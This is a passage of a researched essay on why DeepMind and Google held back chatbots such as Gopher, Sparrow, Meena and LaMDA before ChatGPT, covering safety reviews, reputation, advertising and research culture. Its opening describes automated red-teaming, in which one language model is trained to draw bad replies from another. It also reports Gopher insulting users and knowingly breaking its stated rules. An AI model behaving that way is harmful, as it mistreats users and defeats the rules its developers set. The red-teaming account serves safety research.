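DeepMind's researchers also had concrete evidence that Gopher misbehaved. In work led by Ethan Perez, with Irving as the last author, they automated adversarial testing by using one language model to look for failures in another.

Irving explained the method to Filan. The researchers start by giving the attacking model the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, and let it continue. They collect perhaps a million questions this way and put them all to the target model. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then flags replies that look offensive or otherwise bad. People can check the flagged replies, so the classifier can raise a fair number of false alarms as long as it misses little. The researchers can then fine-tune the attacking model, including by reinforcement learning, to ask questions more likely to draw bad replies.

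The target here was Gopher with its polite chat introduction. According to Rae and colleagues, it repeated discriminatory jokes from its training text, insulted the user and elaborated on inappropriate desires. Occasionally it mentioned a rule before breaking it, as in one reply that began by noting that it was ignoring the request not to discuss political, social and religious issues.

Anyone who had seen these replies had a good reason not to put Gopher on a public web page. The replies are a weaker explanation for why DeepMind held back Sparrow, because DeepMind had trained Sparrow to resist this kind of attack, and paid raters got it to break a rule in only 8% of their attempts.

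### Who could have stopped a release?

Safety researchers were close to the centre of this work. Irving led a team on scalable alignment, the problem of supervising AI systems whose reasoning is too long or complicated for a person to check in full. He also helped design Gopher and its training, worked on the numerical methods that made the training cheaper, and advised on the overall project. Mia Glaese, the first author of the Sparrow paper, had worked on the list of 21 risks and on Gopher's toxicity tests. To launch Sparrow, DeepMind would have needed the help of people who had spent two years cataloguing what could go wrong, which probably gave them some influence but not a veto.

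DeepMind's executives had the formal power to overrule a safety researcher who objected to a release. TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), a profile of Hassabis, described an internal ethics board called the Institutional Review Committee. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, chaired it, and its members came from all parts of the company. When they disagreed, Ibrahim said, the question went to DeepMind's executive leaders for a final decision.

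The only decision about language models that TIME described was whether to publish the Chinchilla research. Hassabis said the board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies might use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". This is good evidence that the board discussed such questions seriously, but not that it kept any model private, which neither Hassabis nor Ibrahim claimed. Ibrahim also gave no real answer when asked what would happen if DeepMind's leaders and Alphabet's disagreed, saying, "We haven't had that issue yet."

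There is therefore little direct evidence either way. Irving gave safety as the reason for withholding Sparrow, but neither he nor Ibrahim described a case where somebody wanted to release a model and a safety researcher or the board stopped it. There may have been no such case, either because the researchers and executives agreed or because nobody had proposed a release.

### Hassabis's warning and the plan for Sparrow

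The profile appeared on 12 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT. In it, Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He was rejecting an old Facebook motto about launching products first and repairing the damage later. He compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material, and said AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation.

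Hassabis could not have made up these worries to excuse losing to ChatGPT, because he made the remark before it came out. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalled that Hassabis had said it to him in November 2022, a few weeks before the release. Hassabis had also held such views for much longer. Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led the visit to DeepMind in 2013, told TIME that Hassabis already wanted to understand the long-term effects of the technology before anyone invented it.

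The profile also reported that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a trial for a limited group of users, sometime in 2023. According to the profile, the delay was to allow work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said.

This is only partly convincing as a safety reason. Sparrow could already show its sources in September 2022, although raters judged about a fifth of the factual answers it gave with evidence to be implausible or unsupported. DeepMind may well have wanted to make the citations more reliable before letting people in, which would be a sensible precaution. But citations were also a selling point because ChatGPT lacked them, and the comparison with ChatGPT must date from after its launch. Perrigo did not say when Hassabis first mentioned the trial. If it was in the November interview, DeepMind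 was moving towards a cautious release of its own accord. If it was in December or January, the plan may have been a response to ChatGPT, and would then explain very little about why Sparrow had stayed private until then.

Hassabis was also becoming less comfortable with publishing research. He complained of "freeloaders", including some countries, that read others' research but contributed none of their own. He suggested that the industry might soon have to stop publishing so openly. His worry was partly about safety and partly about competition, and he did not separate the two.

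### What Mallaby's biography adds

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis draws on far more conversation than any magazine profile, so its view of his motives deserves attention, but so do the terms on which Mallaby worked. At a book launch held by his employer, the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Mallaby said that he had let Hassabis read the text and comment on it without promising "to change a comma". According to CFR's transcript, he also spoke to about a hundred other people, though not to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. CFR's announcement of the book mentions rivals and an estranged cofounder among those interviewed. Rosa Del Mar's *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), a second-hand digest of an interview with Mallaby, adds that Hassabis could veto direct quotations, but that Mallaby could still use the information in them. If so, the book includes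 only the quotations from Hassabis that he was willing to see in print.

According to Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?*, Mallaby first met Hassabis to discuss the book in November 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Nearly everything Hassabis told him about the earlier years was therefore said in hindsight.

At the launch, Mallaby said that Hassabis "really does care about safety, genuinely, sincerely", and attributed this partly to a religious upbringing. To show that he had not simply believed what he was told, he described how a friend met Hassabis at a child's birthday party and lectured him on how to build AI. Hassabis politely told the friend it was a very good idea. The story shows that Hassabis was polite, but it has no bearing on why DeepMind kept Gopher private.

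According to Rosa Del Mar's digest, Mallaby said that DeepMind and Anthropic, another AI company, were reluctant to release chatbots because of toxicity and hallucinations, and that they saw OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT as opportunistic and unfair. The claim is plausible because DeepMind's researchers had written about the same faults in 2021, but a digest is a weak source for it.

Hassabis long favoured what Mallaby calls a "singleton" scenario, in which a single group of elite scientists would build superintelligence safely before anyone else did. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Hassabis imagines gathering them in a secluded research centre, on the model of the Manhattan Project. This plan reflected a real concern with loss of control, which would have been a reason for great secrecy. But Rosa Del Mar reports that, by Mallaby's account, the idea stopped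 being plausible when OpenAI was founded in 2015, five years before Gopher.

DeepMind was not alone in its early interest in safety. Mallaby told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that Hassabis and Shane Legg had met at a lecture on safety, and that OpenAI's founders had talked about being safer than DeepMind. OpenAI went on to release its models, so founders who care about safety can evidently disagree about whether to release a chatbot.

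### Would a worried laboratory have published so much?

DeepMind told its competitors how to train better models for the same money. One would expect a laboratory that feared its own technology to tell them as little as possible, but whether the disclosure counts against the safety explanation depends on what DeepMind feared.

A laboratory that worried mainly about toxic and false replies could consistently publish its research while withholding its models, because a paper doesn't expose anyone to a model's insults or bad medical advice. If it worried about fraud or disinformation, it had more reason to hesitate to publish, because a paper helps other people build models that they might release carelessly. If it feared losing control of much more powerful systems, it had the strongest reason to keep the Chinchilla result quiet. Hassabis's defence that others already knew is reasonable up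 to a point, since silence achieves little once a discovery is out. Still, DeepMind's conduct fits a concern about the everyday harms described in its papers much better than a concern about the danger to civilisation that he described to Perrigo.

Even the everyday harms do not fully explain why DeepMind withheld its models. If they were the reason, access should have widened as the models improved, and someone should have decided how much improvement was enough. Weidinger and colleagues had pointed out that testing is insufficient without such a threshold, and that setting one fairly would require people from outside the laboratory. Irving made a similar point about Sparrow's rules in September 2022, telling VentureBeat that DeepMind's researchers could not be the only ones to decide them. The need for outside input is a respectable reason for delay, but DeepMind never published a threshold,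 and Sparrow, like Gopher, stayed closed to the public.

It is also hard to see why safety would have ruled out a small trial. DeepMind's own researchers had recommended limited or staged release in both of their 2021 papers. Weidinger and colleagues had complained that there was little research on how people behave with powerful chatbots, partly because researchers in that field lacked access to them. A few dozen invited academics could have begun to fill that gap in 2021 at little risk to anybody. OpenAI had been giving selected outsiders access to GPT-3 since June 2020. Concern for users is a good explanation for why DeepMind did not open Sparrow to everyone, but a poor one for why it gave no outsiders access to Gopher. DeepMind may have worried that a tester would post an embarrassing reply, but that would mainly have put the company's reputation at risk.

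## How far did Google's fear for its reputation and its search business hold models back?

Google's managers in California had already faced this worry with their own chatbot, Meena, which Google Brain announced in January 2020, almost a year before DeepMind trained Gopher. For about two years, Google Brain's engineers kept asking to let outsiders use Meena or its successor, LaMDA, and the managers kept refusing. The managers' reasons are better documented than DeepMind's, largely because former employees talked to reporters.

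### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started Meena as a side project. It had 2.6 billion parameters, less than 1% as many as Gopher, and was trained on public social media conversations. In tests described in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), paid raters chatted with Meena and several older chatbots, then judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it would suit dozens of other remarks, so it fails the second test. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%.

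Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google would not open a demonstration of Meena to outsiders for the time being, because it was hard to make the model safe and unbiased. They added that Google might share the model itself with researchers in the coming months. The team wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Google's leaders refused, saying Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which quotes him, is a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article and the fullest account of these years.

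Noam Shazeer, a Google Brain engineer who had helped invent the transformer, then joined the project. The team used far more text and computing power to turn Meena into LaMDA, whose largest version had 137 billion parameters, about half as many as Gopher.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a system that wrote several candidate replies to each message. A classifier trained on raters' judgements removed the replies that looked unsafe, and the system ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were. It could also consult a search tool, a calculator and a translator, and correct its draft.

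The team found that making the model larger improved its conversation but improved safety and factual support much less. Fine-tuning helped with all three. In one trial, LaMDA played Mount Everest and taught people about the mountain. Raters found 65% of its replies helpful, against 18% for a version without fine-tuning, but about 30% of the replies contained facts that the raters could not trace to a known source. When LaMDA recommended music, about 7% of its replies included a broken link.

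Thoppilan and colleagues called this a recipe for eventually building versions ready for products. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), a blog post on the same work, called the effort to measure safety "very early work". These are good reasons not to release LaMDA to everyone who uses Google, but weaker reasons for refusing a few academics access.

### The requests and the resignations

De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot. They also tried to get it into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used every month, and later asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA's answers, but according to Fox Business, executives would not approve the demonstration.

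The public first heard of LaMDA in May 2021, when Pichai played two recorded conversations at Google's annual conference. In one, LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and in the other as a paper aeroplane. 9to5Google reported that Google meant to use the technology in Assistant, Search and its office software, but that no product contained it yet.

When the two engineers prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he didn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI, where users chat with simulated characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

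Google's spokesman gave a different account. He said the chatbot had gone through many reviews and been kept from wider release for various reasons, and that there was a big gap between an interesting prototype and a product people could safely use every day. The gap was real, but it doesn't explain why researchers couldn't have access. Pichai's intervention also shows that the question had reached the top of the company, and he let one of the transformer's inventors leave without offering him what he wanted.

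### Where the caution came from

In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users goaded it into praising Hitler and calling for a race war, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Some Google employees had Tay in mind when they worried about Meena. Tay showed companies that some people will try to make a chatbot say the worst thing possible, and that the company will get the blame.

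Google had its own embarrassment with Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants and booked tables. According to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the demonstration caused a backlash because Duplex did not disclose that it was a machine. Tay had failed in public, whereas people objected to Duplex because it was convincing. A better chatbot would therefore lead to fewer failures like Tay's but more objections like those to Duplex.

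In 2018 Google employees also revolted over Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google dropped the project, and Pichai announced seven AI Principles, including promises to limit unfair bias and to build and test systems for safety. Managers could now cite written principles when refusing a release, as Nemade says they did with Meena. Thoppilan and colleagues also derived LaMDA's safety rules from the principles.

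Timnit Gebru's departure in late 2020 made language models a sensitive subject inside Google. She helped lead its Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it in an email. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough.

Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and Pichai apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's departure, according to Kahn (2022) in *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*. Months later Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. In May 2021 it promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, a week before Pichai showed LaMDA on stage.

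The affair gave Google a reason to be careful about its next language model, but it also weakens the claim that Google held LaMDA back out of concern for users. The company had parted on bad terms with a researcher who was writing about the risks of such models. A company that mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity might well resist both publishing the paper and releasing LaMDA.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations with LaMDA in 2022 and claimed that it was sentient. Google said his concerns had no merit and fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" had said in January of that year that people tend to attribute a personality to chatbots, even when they know they are talking to a machine.

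According to Lemoine, Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but dropped the idea when his conclusions started arguments inside the company. He is the only source for this account, which gives him a large part in the decision. He also told reporters that Google had planned a full public release for the end of 2022. If he was right about either plan, Google was closer to releasing a chatbot than its public statements suggested.

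According to Nemade, the first refusal came in 2020 at the latest, so Lemoine's claim cannot have caused it, and the Gebru affair most likely did not either. Shazeer and De Freitas had also left before Lemoine made his claim. Tay, Duplex and the AI Principles came early enough to explain the first refusals, and the later affairs gave already nervous managers more reason to worry.

### AI Test Kitchen

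Google eventually let some outsiders talk to LaMDA. On 25 August 2022 it began rolling out an app called AI Test Kitchen to small groups in the United States who had asked for access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). The app offered three narrow demonstrations, one of which was limited to conversations about dogs. Google (2022) wrote that it felt "a great responsibility to get this right".

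Pichai explained these limits in April 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said Google had no complete version of LaMDA that had been through RLHF, and that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic", so Google could not have released it at the time.

That is hard to reconcile with what James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, told Kahn in September 2022. Manyika said that people had flagged fewer than 0.01% of LaMDA's replies as toxic, and that its filters seemed to work. Both men could be right if Pichai had seen an earlier version, or one without filters. Manyika's figure also leaves out false statements, and is weak evidence of what determined attackers could have made LaMDA do. But if the filters worked as well as he said, toxic language was a poor reason to restrict LaMDA to talking about dogs that autumn. Manyika gave another reason for withholding the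 most advanced models, which was that people might misuse them.

### Trust, liability and advertising

Google had three commercial reasons to be wary of a chatbot, and they don't all lead to the same behaviour.

First, executives feared that people who had seen Google's chatbot talk nonsense would start to doubt its search results too, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Google already used transformers inside Search to interpret queries and web pages, and Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that they had produced some of the biggest improvements in search quality of the period. But a mistake by one of those models gives the user a slightly worse list of links, while a mistake by a chatbot gives the user a false statement from Google.

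Legal liability was a separate worry. A chatbot gives Google's own answer instead of links to what others have written. Employees told The Washington Post that Google could face more liability if such an answer was harmful or plagiarised. A former AI researcher at the company said that many people there were nervous about giving a single, authoritative answer, and that Google did not want the responsibility.

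Chatbots also threatened Google's advertising revenue, because a single answer leaves less room for adverts than a page of results. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor* called this a case of the "innovator's dilemma", Clayton Christensen's term for the difficulty that established companies have in adopting technologies that undercut their own business. If a page of search results earned five cents on average and a chatbot's answer to the same question earned two, a start-up that launched the chatbot would gain two cents per question, while Google would lose three.

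A more accurate chatbot would ease concerns about trust and some of those about liability, but it would make the advertising problem worse because more people would use it instead of searching. So if lost advertising had been the main obstacle, making LaMDA more accurate would not have brought it closer to release.

Protecting advertising revenue doesn't explain the early refusals very well. Google's leaders turned down even a trial with a few researchers, which would have cost the company almost no advertising revenue. Fear of bad publicity is the better explanation for 2020, because a leaked conversation in which Meena insulted somebody could have done damage however small the trial was. Advertising would have mattered more for the proposals to put chat into Search, which employees had been making in memos for years. Still, Google had not ruled out the idea. Elizabeth Reid, its vice president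 of search, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been running internal demonstrations of search with generated answers since early 2022.

No Google executive publicly gave the risk of losing advertising revenue as a reason for holding LaMDA back, but executives would be unlikely to say so even if it was one. The evidence for this motive comes from current and former employees, most of them anonymous, and from Google's reliance on advertising revenue.

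### The meeting of December 2022

About a week after ChatGPT appeared, Google held an all-staff meeting. One of the most popular questions was whether Google had missed an opportunity, "considering we've had Lamda for a while". CNBC reported the answers, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quoted the report at length.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said that Google had much more "reputational risk" than OpenAI and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He said the technology was not ready for a broad launch. For anything like search, the main problem was getting facts right, and for other uses it was bias, toxicity and safety. Pichai added that a mistake would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers.

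BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had just told ChatGPT's users it was a mistake to rely on it "for anything important right now". Altman risked little by saying this about an experiment from a company that few people had heard of. Google could have put a similar warning on a separate demonstration, but not on Search.

Dean and Pichai had good reason to make the delay sound deliberate, because they were answering worried employees. But their answer matches what Google had been doing since 2020, which makes it more believable. They also told staff that the caution had limits. Dean said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", and Pichai promised "a lot" for 2023.

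Gebru told The Washington Post in January 2023 that Google had been slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. Now that ChatGPT might threaten the core business, she said, "maybe they should take a risk". She also said that the people who warned about harms had never had much power at Google: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

Gebru had good reason to think badly of Google, but her account and Dean's are compatible. Dean described what Google could lose from a release, and she pointed out that it had little to gain. A rival's chatbot changes that calculation even if Google's own model stays the same. In the invented figures above, Google loses three cents when its chatbot answers a question that would otherwise have gone to Search. Once people can take the question to ChatGPT, Google may have to choose between earning two cents and earning nothing.

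Her account also explains why Google's tolerance for risk could change so fast, which Dean's does not. Dean's reasons imply that Google would keep LaMDA internal until its answers were reliable. On Gebru's view, Google would release it as soon as holding it back hurt the company more than releasing it. By January, Google was already planning faster reviews.

### What Pichai and Brin said later

At a conference in October 2025, Pichai gave OpenAI credit for going first and said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. He said the chatbot had not reached a level at which "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. This repeats the argument from the staff meeting that the standard a product has to meet depends on which company releases it.

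On Cheeky Pint, six months later, he put more weight on LaMDA's defects, though he also said Google's experience with search quality had given it a "higher bar". He described LaMDA as an early version of ChatGPT and said Google had been working out how to release it. Lemoine's claim about a planned launch in late 2022 partly supports this. But he said "a few months" with three years of hindsight, and Google had been turning down its own engineers since 2020.

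Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2024 that the company was "too timid to deploy" language models, according to Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*. In December 2025 he told a Stanford audience that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He also said that Google had not taken the transformer seriously enough after publishing it, or invested enough in computing power to build larger models. The transcript is in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025).

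Brin's version deserves some extra weight because it makes his company look bad. He and Pichai agree that Google was afraid of how people would react to a chatbot's mistakes. But Pichai still thinks a launch would have been very risky, while Brin counts the delay among the ways Google "messed up". Neither mentioned advertising in these remarks.

### Did any of this bind DeepMind?

There is no direct evidence that Google stopped DeepMind from releasing a language model. Nemade, Lemoine, Dean, Pichai and Brin were talking about Google's own chatbots. When Geoffrey Irving explained why DeepMind had not released Sparrow, he cited its flaws and did not mention Google. Lila Ibrahim said that DeepMind and Alphabet had not yet had the kind of disagreement that would show who had the last word.

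The refusals at Google came to light because De Freitas and Shazeer pushed hard for a release, told colleagues how frustrated they were, and left. If people at DeepMind had fought as hard for Gopher or Sparrow and lost, one of them would probably have said so by now, so this silence is some evidence that they didn't. But they may not have asked because they expected Google to refuse. DeepMind's founders had tried to win more independence from Google and failed in 2021, and staff could see that Google was holding back LaMDA.

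Google's motives applied to DeepMind's models too. Newspapers would have treated an offensive reply from Sparrow as an embarrassment for Google, even if the website carried DeepMind's name. Sparrow was also arguably the greater threat to advertising, because a single answer with its evidence beside it comes very close to replacing the results page.

On the other hand, Google could have released a chatbot under DeepMind's name. The Decoder suggested in January 2023 that Google might launch a commercial one this way, to compete with OpenAI while leaving its own search engine alone. That option had existed throughout 2022 and would have been an obvious choice if Google's managers had wanted a chatbot on the market and feared only for the Google brand, but there is no sign that they tried it.

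The two laboratories shared their worries about language models, but much less of their engineering. Thoppilan and colleagues cited DeepMind's list of 21 risks and wrote that dealing with them was still an open area of research. Pichai explained the limits on AI Test Kitchen by saying that Google lacked a chatbot trained from start to finish with RLHF. In September 2022, a few weeks after the app opened, DeepMind published a paper about such a chatbot, Sparrow. Google could have asked for it, or DeepMind could have offered it. The only plan anyone has described for letting outsiders use Sparrow is the private trial that Hassabis mentioned to TIME, and he may have formed that plan only after ChatGPT came out.

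## Was DeepMind trying to build a chatbot at all?

If Hassabis only considered letting outsiders try Sparrow after ChatGPT came out, then before that there was no launch for DeepMind's safety researchers or Google's managers to stop. DeepMind's founders had set out to build artificial general intelligence through programs that learn by acting, and for years they gave language a low priority.

### Learning by acting

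In his business plan for DeepMind, Hassabis dismissed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" as an influential mistake, according to Mallaby's biography. Hassabis called his objection the grounding problem. An AI system of the 1990s could store the statement that a dog has legs, but it could not tell which pixels in a picture of a dog were the legs, because its words were connected only to other words. Hassabis thought a machine would have to connect words to things by acting, either with a robot body or inside a simulation.

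According to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), he argued in an early lecture that AI researchers should copy the brain's general methods of handling information but not its physical structure. His example was how the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them.

DeepMind therefore concentrated on agents, programs that choose actions. It trained them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and does more of whatever earns a reward. Games suited this method because the score can serve as the reward. Hassabis told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that games had been "the perfect proving ground" for algorithms. An agent can also play against itself, which mattered for Go because there were too few records of games between strong players to learn from. DeepMind went from Atari games to Go and then to StarCraft II, in which players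 act continuously and see only part of the map.

In 2017 DeepMind built a simulated natural landscape called Gaia, which Mallaby described in UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*. DeepMind's researchers suspected that human intelligence had developed by dealing with the irregularity of nature, where no two bushes are alike, rather than with the flat surfaces and right angles of buildings and furniture. Agents were supposed to learn tasks in Gaia, such as picking apples, and the researchers imagined showing the landscape on a wall-sized screen in their new London offices. But DeepMind didn't have enough computing power to make the project work.

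An agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Suppose that picking an apple takes 20 correct moves in a row, and that an untrained agent chooses at random among four moves each time. It will succeed about once in a trillion attempts (4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²). Text turned out to be much easier to learn from than a simulated forest, because the training text shows a language model which token came next at every step.

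### How GPT-3 changed Hassabis's mind

OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. Mallaby told UX Magazine that Hassabis was unimpressed because he thought learning from text alone was a dead end. According to a passage of the biography quoted in *Book review*, he and his colleagues also disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer thinks that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with size, and so fell behind for a while. According to Rosa Del Mar's digest of a Mallaby interview, DeepMind also had no team in place to exploit the transformer after Google published it in 2017.

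GPT-3 made Hassabis reconsider in 2020, because its answers no longer looked like regurgitated text. He eventually concluded that he had misjudged two things, one of which was grounding, the connection between language and the physical world. The people who write text and those who rate a chatbot's answers have lived in that world, so a model can learn a good deal about it from them.

The other was the variety of human life. Hassabis told Mallaby he would once have guessed that possible human behaviours amounted to something like 10⁵⁰ bits of information. The internet holds roughly fourteen trillion (10¹³) words, and that seems to be enough to capture most of what people do. He was loosely comparing bits with words, but the gap is so large that the units hardly matter. If his first guess had been right, training a model on the whole internet would have exposed it to almost none of the range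 of human behaviour.

Hassabis gave this account after ChatGPT's release, when he had an obvious reason to explain why he had been slow. But the business plan dates from DeepMind's founding, so he did not invent his doubts about language afterwards.

Hassabis was still not fully convinced in 2022 that DeepMind should focus on language. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that year, before ChatGPT came out, he said of language, "I don't think it's the only modality that matters." He talked instead about Gato, a single DeepMind model that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. He called it "our most general agent" so far and said DeepMind was making it much larger. By then DeepMind had already published Chinchilla, a large language model.

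In the same conversation, Fridman suggested that general intelligence would have its real impact on the world through language, and Hassabis agreed. So he understood in principle that people would judge an AI system by talking to it, but he doesn't seem to have concluded that DeepMind should give the public a system to talk to.

### Why DeepMind did not build GPT-3

In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, former DeepMind employee Godwin (2023) made the best-known case that the laboratory's culture was to blame. The argument started from the fact that GPT-3 did not solve anything. A Go program either beats the champion or doesn't, and biologists can check a predicted protein structure against a measured one. But nobody knew in advance how long OpenAI would have to train GPT-3 before it counted as a success, and question-answering tests don't measure what it is like to use.

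He also thought that academic researchers undervalue this kind of work. Building GPT-3 largely meant making very large software systems run reliably, and conference reviewers tend to reject papers about such work for lack of novelty. Comparatively few of the people who worked on GPT-3 had a traditional elite background in machine learning research. He argued that a laboratory that judges itself by its papers in top journals and conferences was very unlikely to put a lot of money into a project with no clear route to such a paper.

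Independent evidence supports this picture of DeepMind. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years there, told Smith that it had hired senior engineers and researchers and asked them "to replicate an academic setting within industry". According to the same article, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022. People who publish that successfully will naturally see a paper as the end of a project.

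The size of the risk was another obstacle. In 2019 it was far from clear that training a network to predict internet text would produce anything remarkable, and OpenAI would have lost a great deal of money and time if it had failed. Godwin pointed out that OpenAI had something to prove, because people commonly saw it as a company without a clear focus. DeepMind already had AlphaGo, so it had much less reason to take such a risk.

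DeepMind's culture convincingly explains why OpenAI got there first, but it did not make work on large language models impossible. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and DeepMind finished training Gopher around the end of that year. DeepMind had spent several months of 2020 collecting the text, so it must have committed to the project very soon after the GPT-3 paper, if not before. Gopher was also well over 50% larger than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (Fortune, 2021).

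GPT-3 had removed most of the obstacles that Godwin described. DeepMind could now try to beat GPT-3's published scores, and doing so on a hundred tests would give it a paper that other researchers would respect. The project was also much less risky once OpenAI had shown that the method worked. Gopher therefore suited DeepMind's culture in a way that GPT-3 would not have a year earlier.

The same culture, in which people saw the paper as the product, may still help explain why DeepMind then spent most of 2021 testing Gopher and writing papers about it. Godwin himself distinguished this culture from ability, writing that DeepMind clearly had the skill and resources to build large language models and serve them to users. He thought OpenAI's lead came mostly from shipping quickly rather than from making discoveries faster.

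### Who paid DeepMind

DeepMind also had little financial reason to look for users. It began with no revenue and earned more when Google started using its work, including the speech generator WaveNet and features for Android phones, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. It had outside contracts, such as one with Britain's National Health Service, and had made a profit every year since 2020, Smith reported in 2023.

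That profit is weaker evidence of commercial skill than it would be for most companies, because DeepMind's main customer was also its owner, and its income depended heavily on how much Alphabet was willing to pay. To keep that income, DeepMind had to convince Alphabet's executives that its research was valuable, which it could do with a scientific breakthrough or an improvement to an existing Google product. A free chatbot would have used a lot of computing power and brought in no revenue at first. OpenAI, by contrast, sold access to GPT-3 partly because it needed the money.

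DeepMind had no consumer product of its own and no sales force to sell an API to businesses. It could have hired people or borrowed them from Google's cloud business, but it had no reason to.

DeepMind's work on protein folding had an obvious commercial use in drug discovery, and in 2021 DeepMind spun out a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, to pursue it. Hassabis, who had run a video game company before DeepMind, also took charge of Isomorphic, so he was evidently not opposed to making money from research. The separate company let DeepMind remain a research laboratory, but nobody set up a similar one for its language models.

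### The failed bid for independence

While DeepMind was training Gopher, its leaders were trying to loosen Google's control. The negotiations lasted about two years, Analytics India Magazine reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. The founders wanted the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought it was a better way to control powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) describes a partial spin-out as another option. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021.

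DeepMind therefore had Gopher for about four months while it was still negotiating. The talks can't have been the main reason it kept Gopher private, because it continued to do so for a year and a half after they failed, and none of the press reports linked the talks to language models. They may have contributed, since people who want to keep powerful AI out of one corporation's control have a reason not to give that corporation a valuable new product, particularly during a negotiation. But a product could also have helped DeepMind, because with paying customers it could have argued that it no longer needed Google's money.

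The talks may have mattered less than their outcome. Singh reported that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. This is hard to reconcile with the review committee Ibrahim described to TIME, whose members came from across DeepMind, unless there were two bodies. If the Google board did review language models, then from 2021 onwards Google had a formal way to block a release, though no one has described it doing so.

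Even without a veto, the failure made clear that a popular chatbot would have become a Google product, with Google's managers deciding how to run it. DeepMind's researchers could, however, expect credit for a paper. That difference would have made a launch less attractive to people who had joined to do research.

DeepMind never got its independence. When Hassabis gave up daily control in August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai, without the title of DeepMind chief executive, according to Nolan.

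### The interview in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung

Ruth Fulterer of the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung met Hassabis at Davos in January 2023 and asked how he had reacted on first trying ChatGPT. He said he had been surprised mainly by its users. He already knew such systems, because Google and DeepMind had been researching them too, but he had not expected one to spread so fast. The interview, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), appeared on 6 February, the day Google announced Bard.

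This is some of the best evidence for the strategic explanation. A laboratory that doesn't expect the public to care about chatbots has no reason to prepare one for launch or seriously debate whether to release it. The admission is also believable because he would have sounded better saying that he had foreseen the demand and held back on principle.

Hassabis also told Fulterer that, as a researcher, he was a little disappointed by how inelegant the solution was, since it relied on the brute force of more data and computing power. But he said this approach gave the best results, so DeepMind was building on it too.

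His disappointment fits what Mallaby and Godwin wrote about DeepMind's taste in research. But DeepMind had already built Gopher and Chinchilla by the same inelegant method. Taste may have made the laboratory start late, but it can't explain why it built these models and then kept them private.

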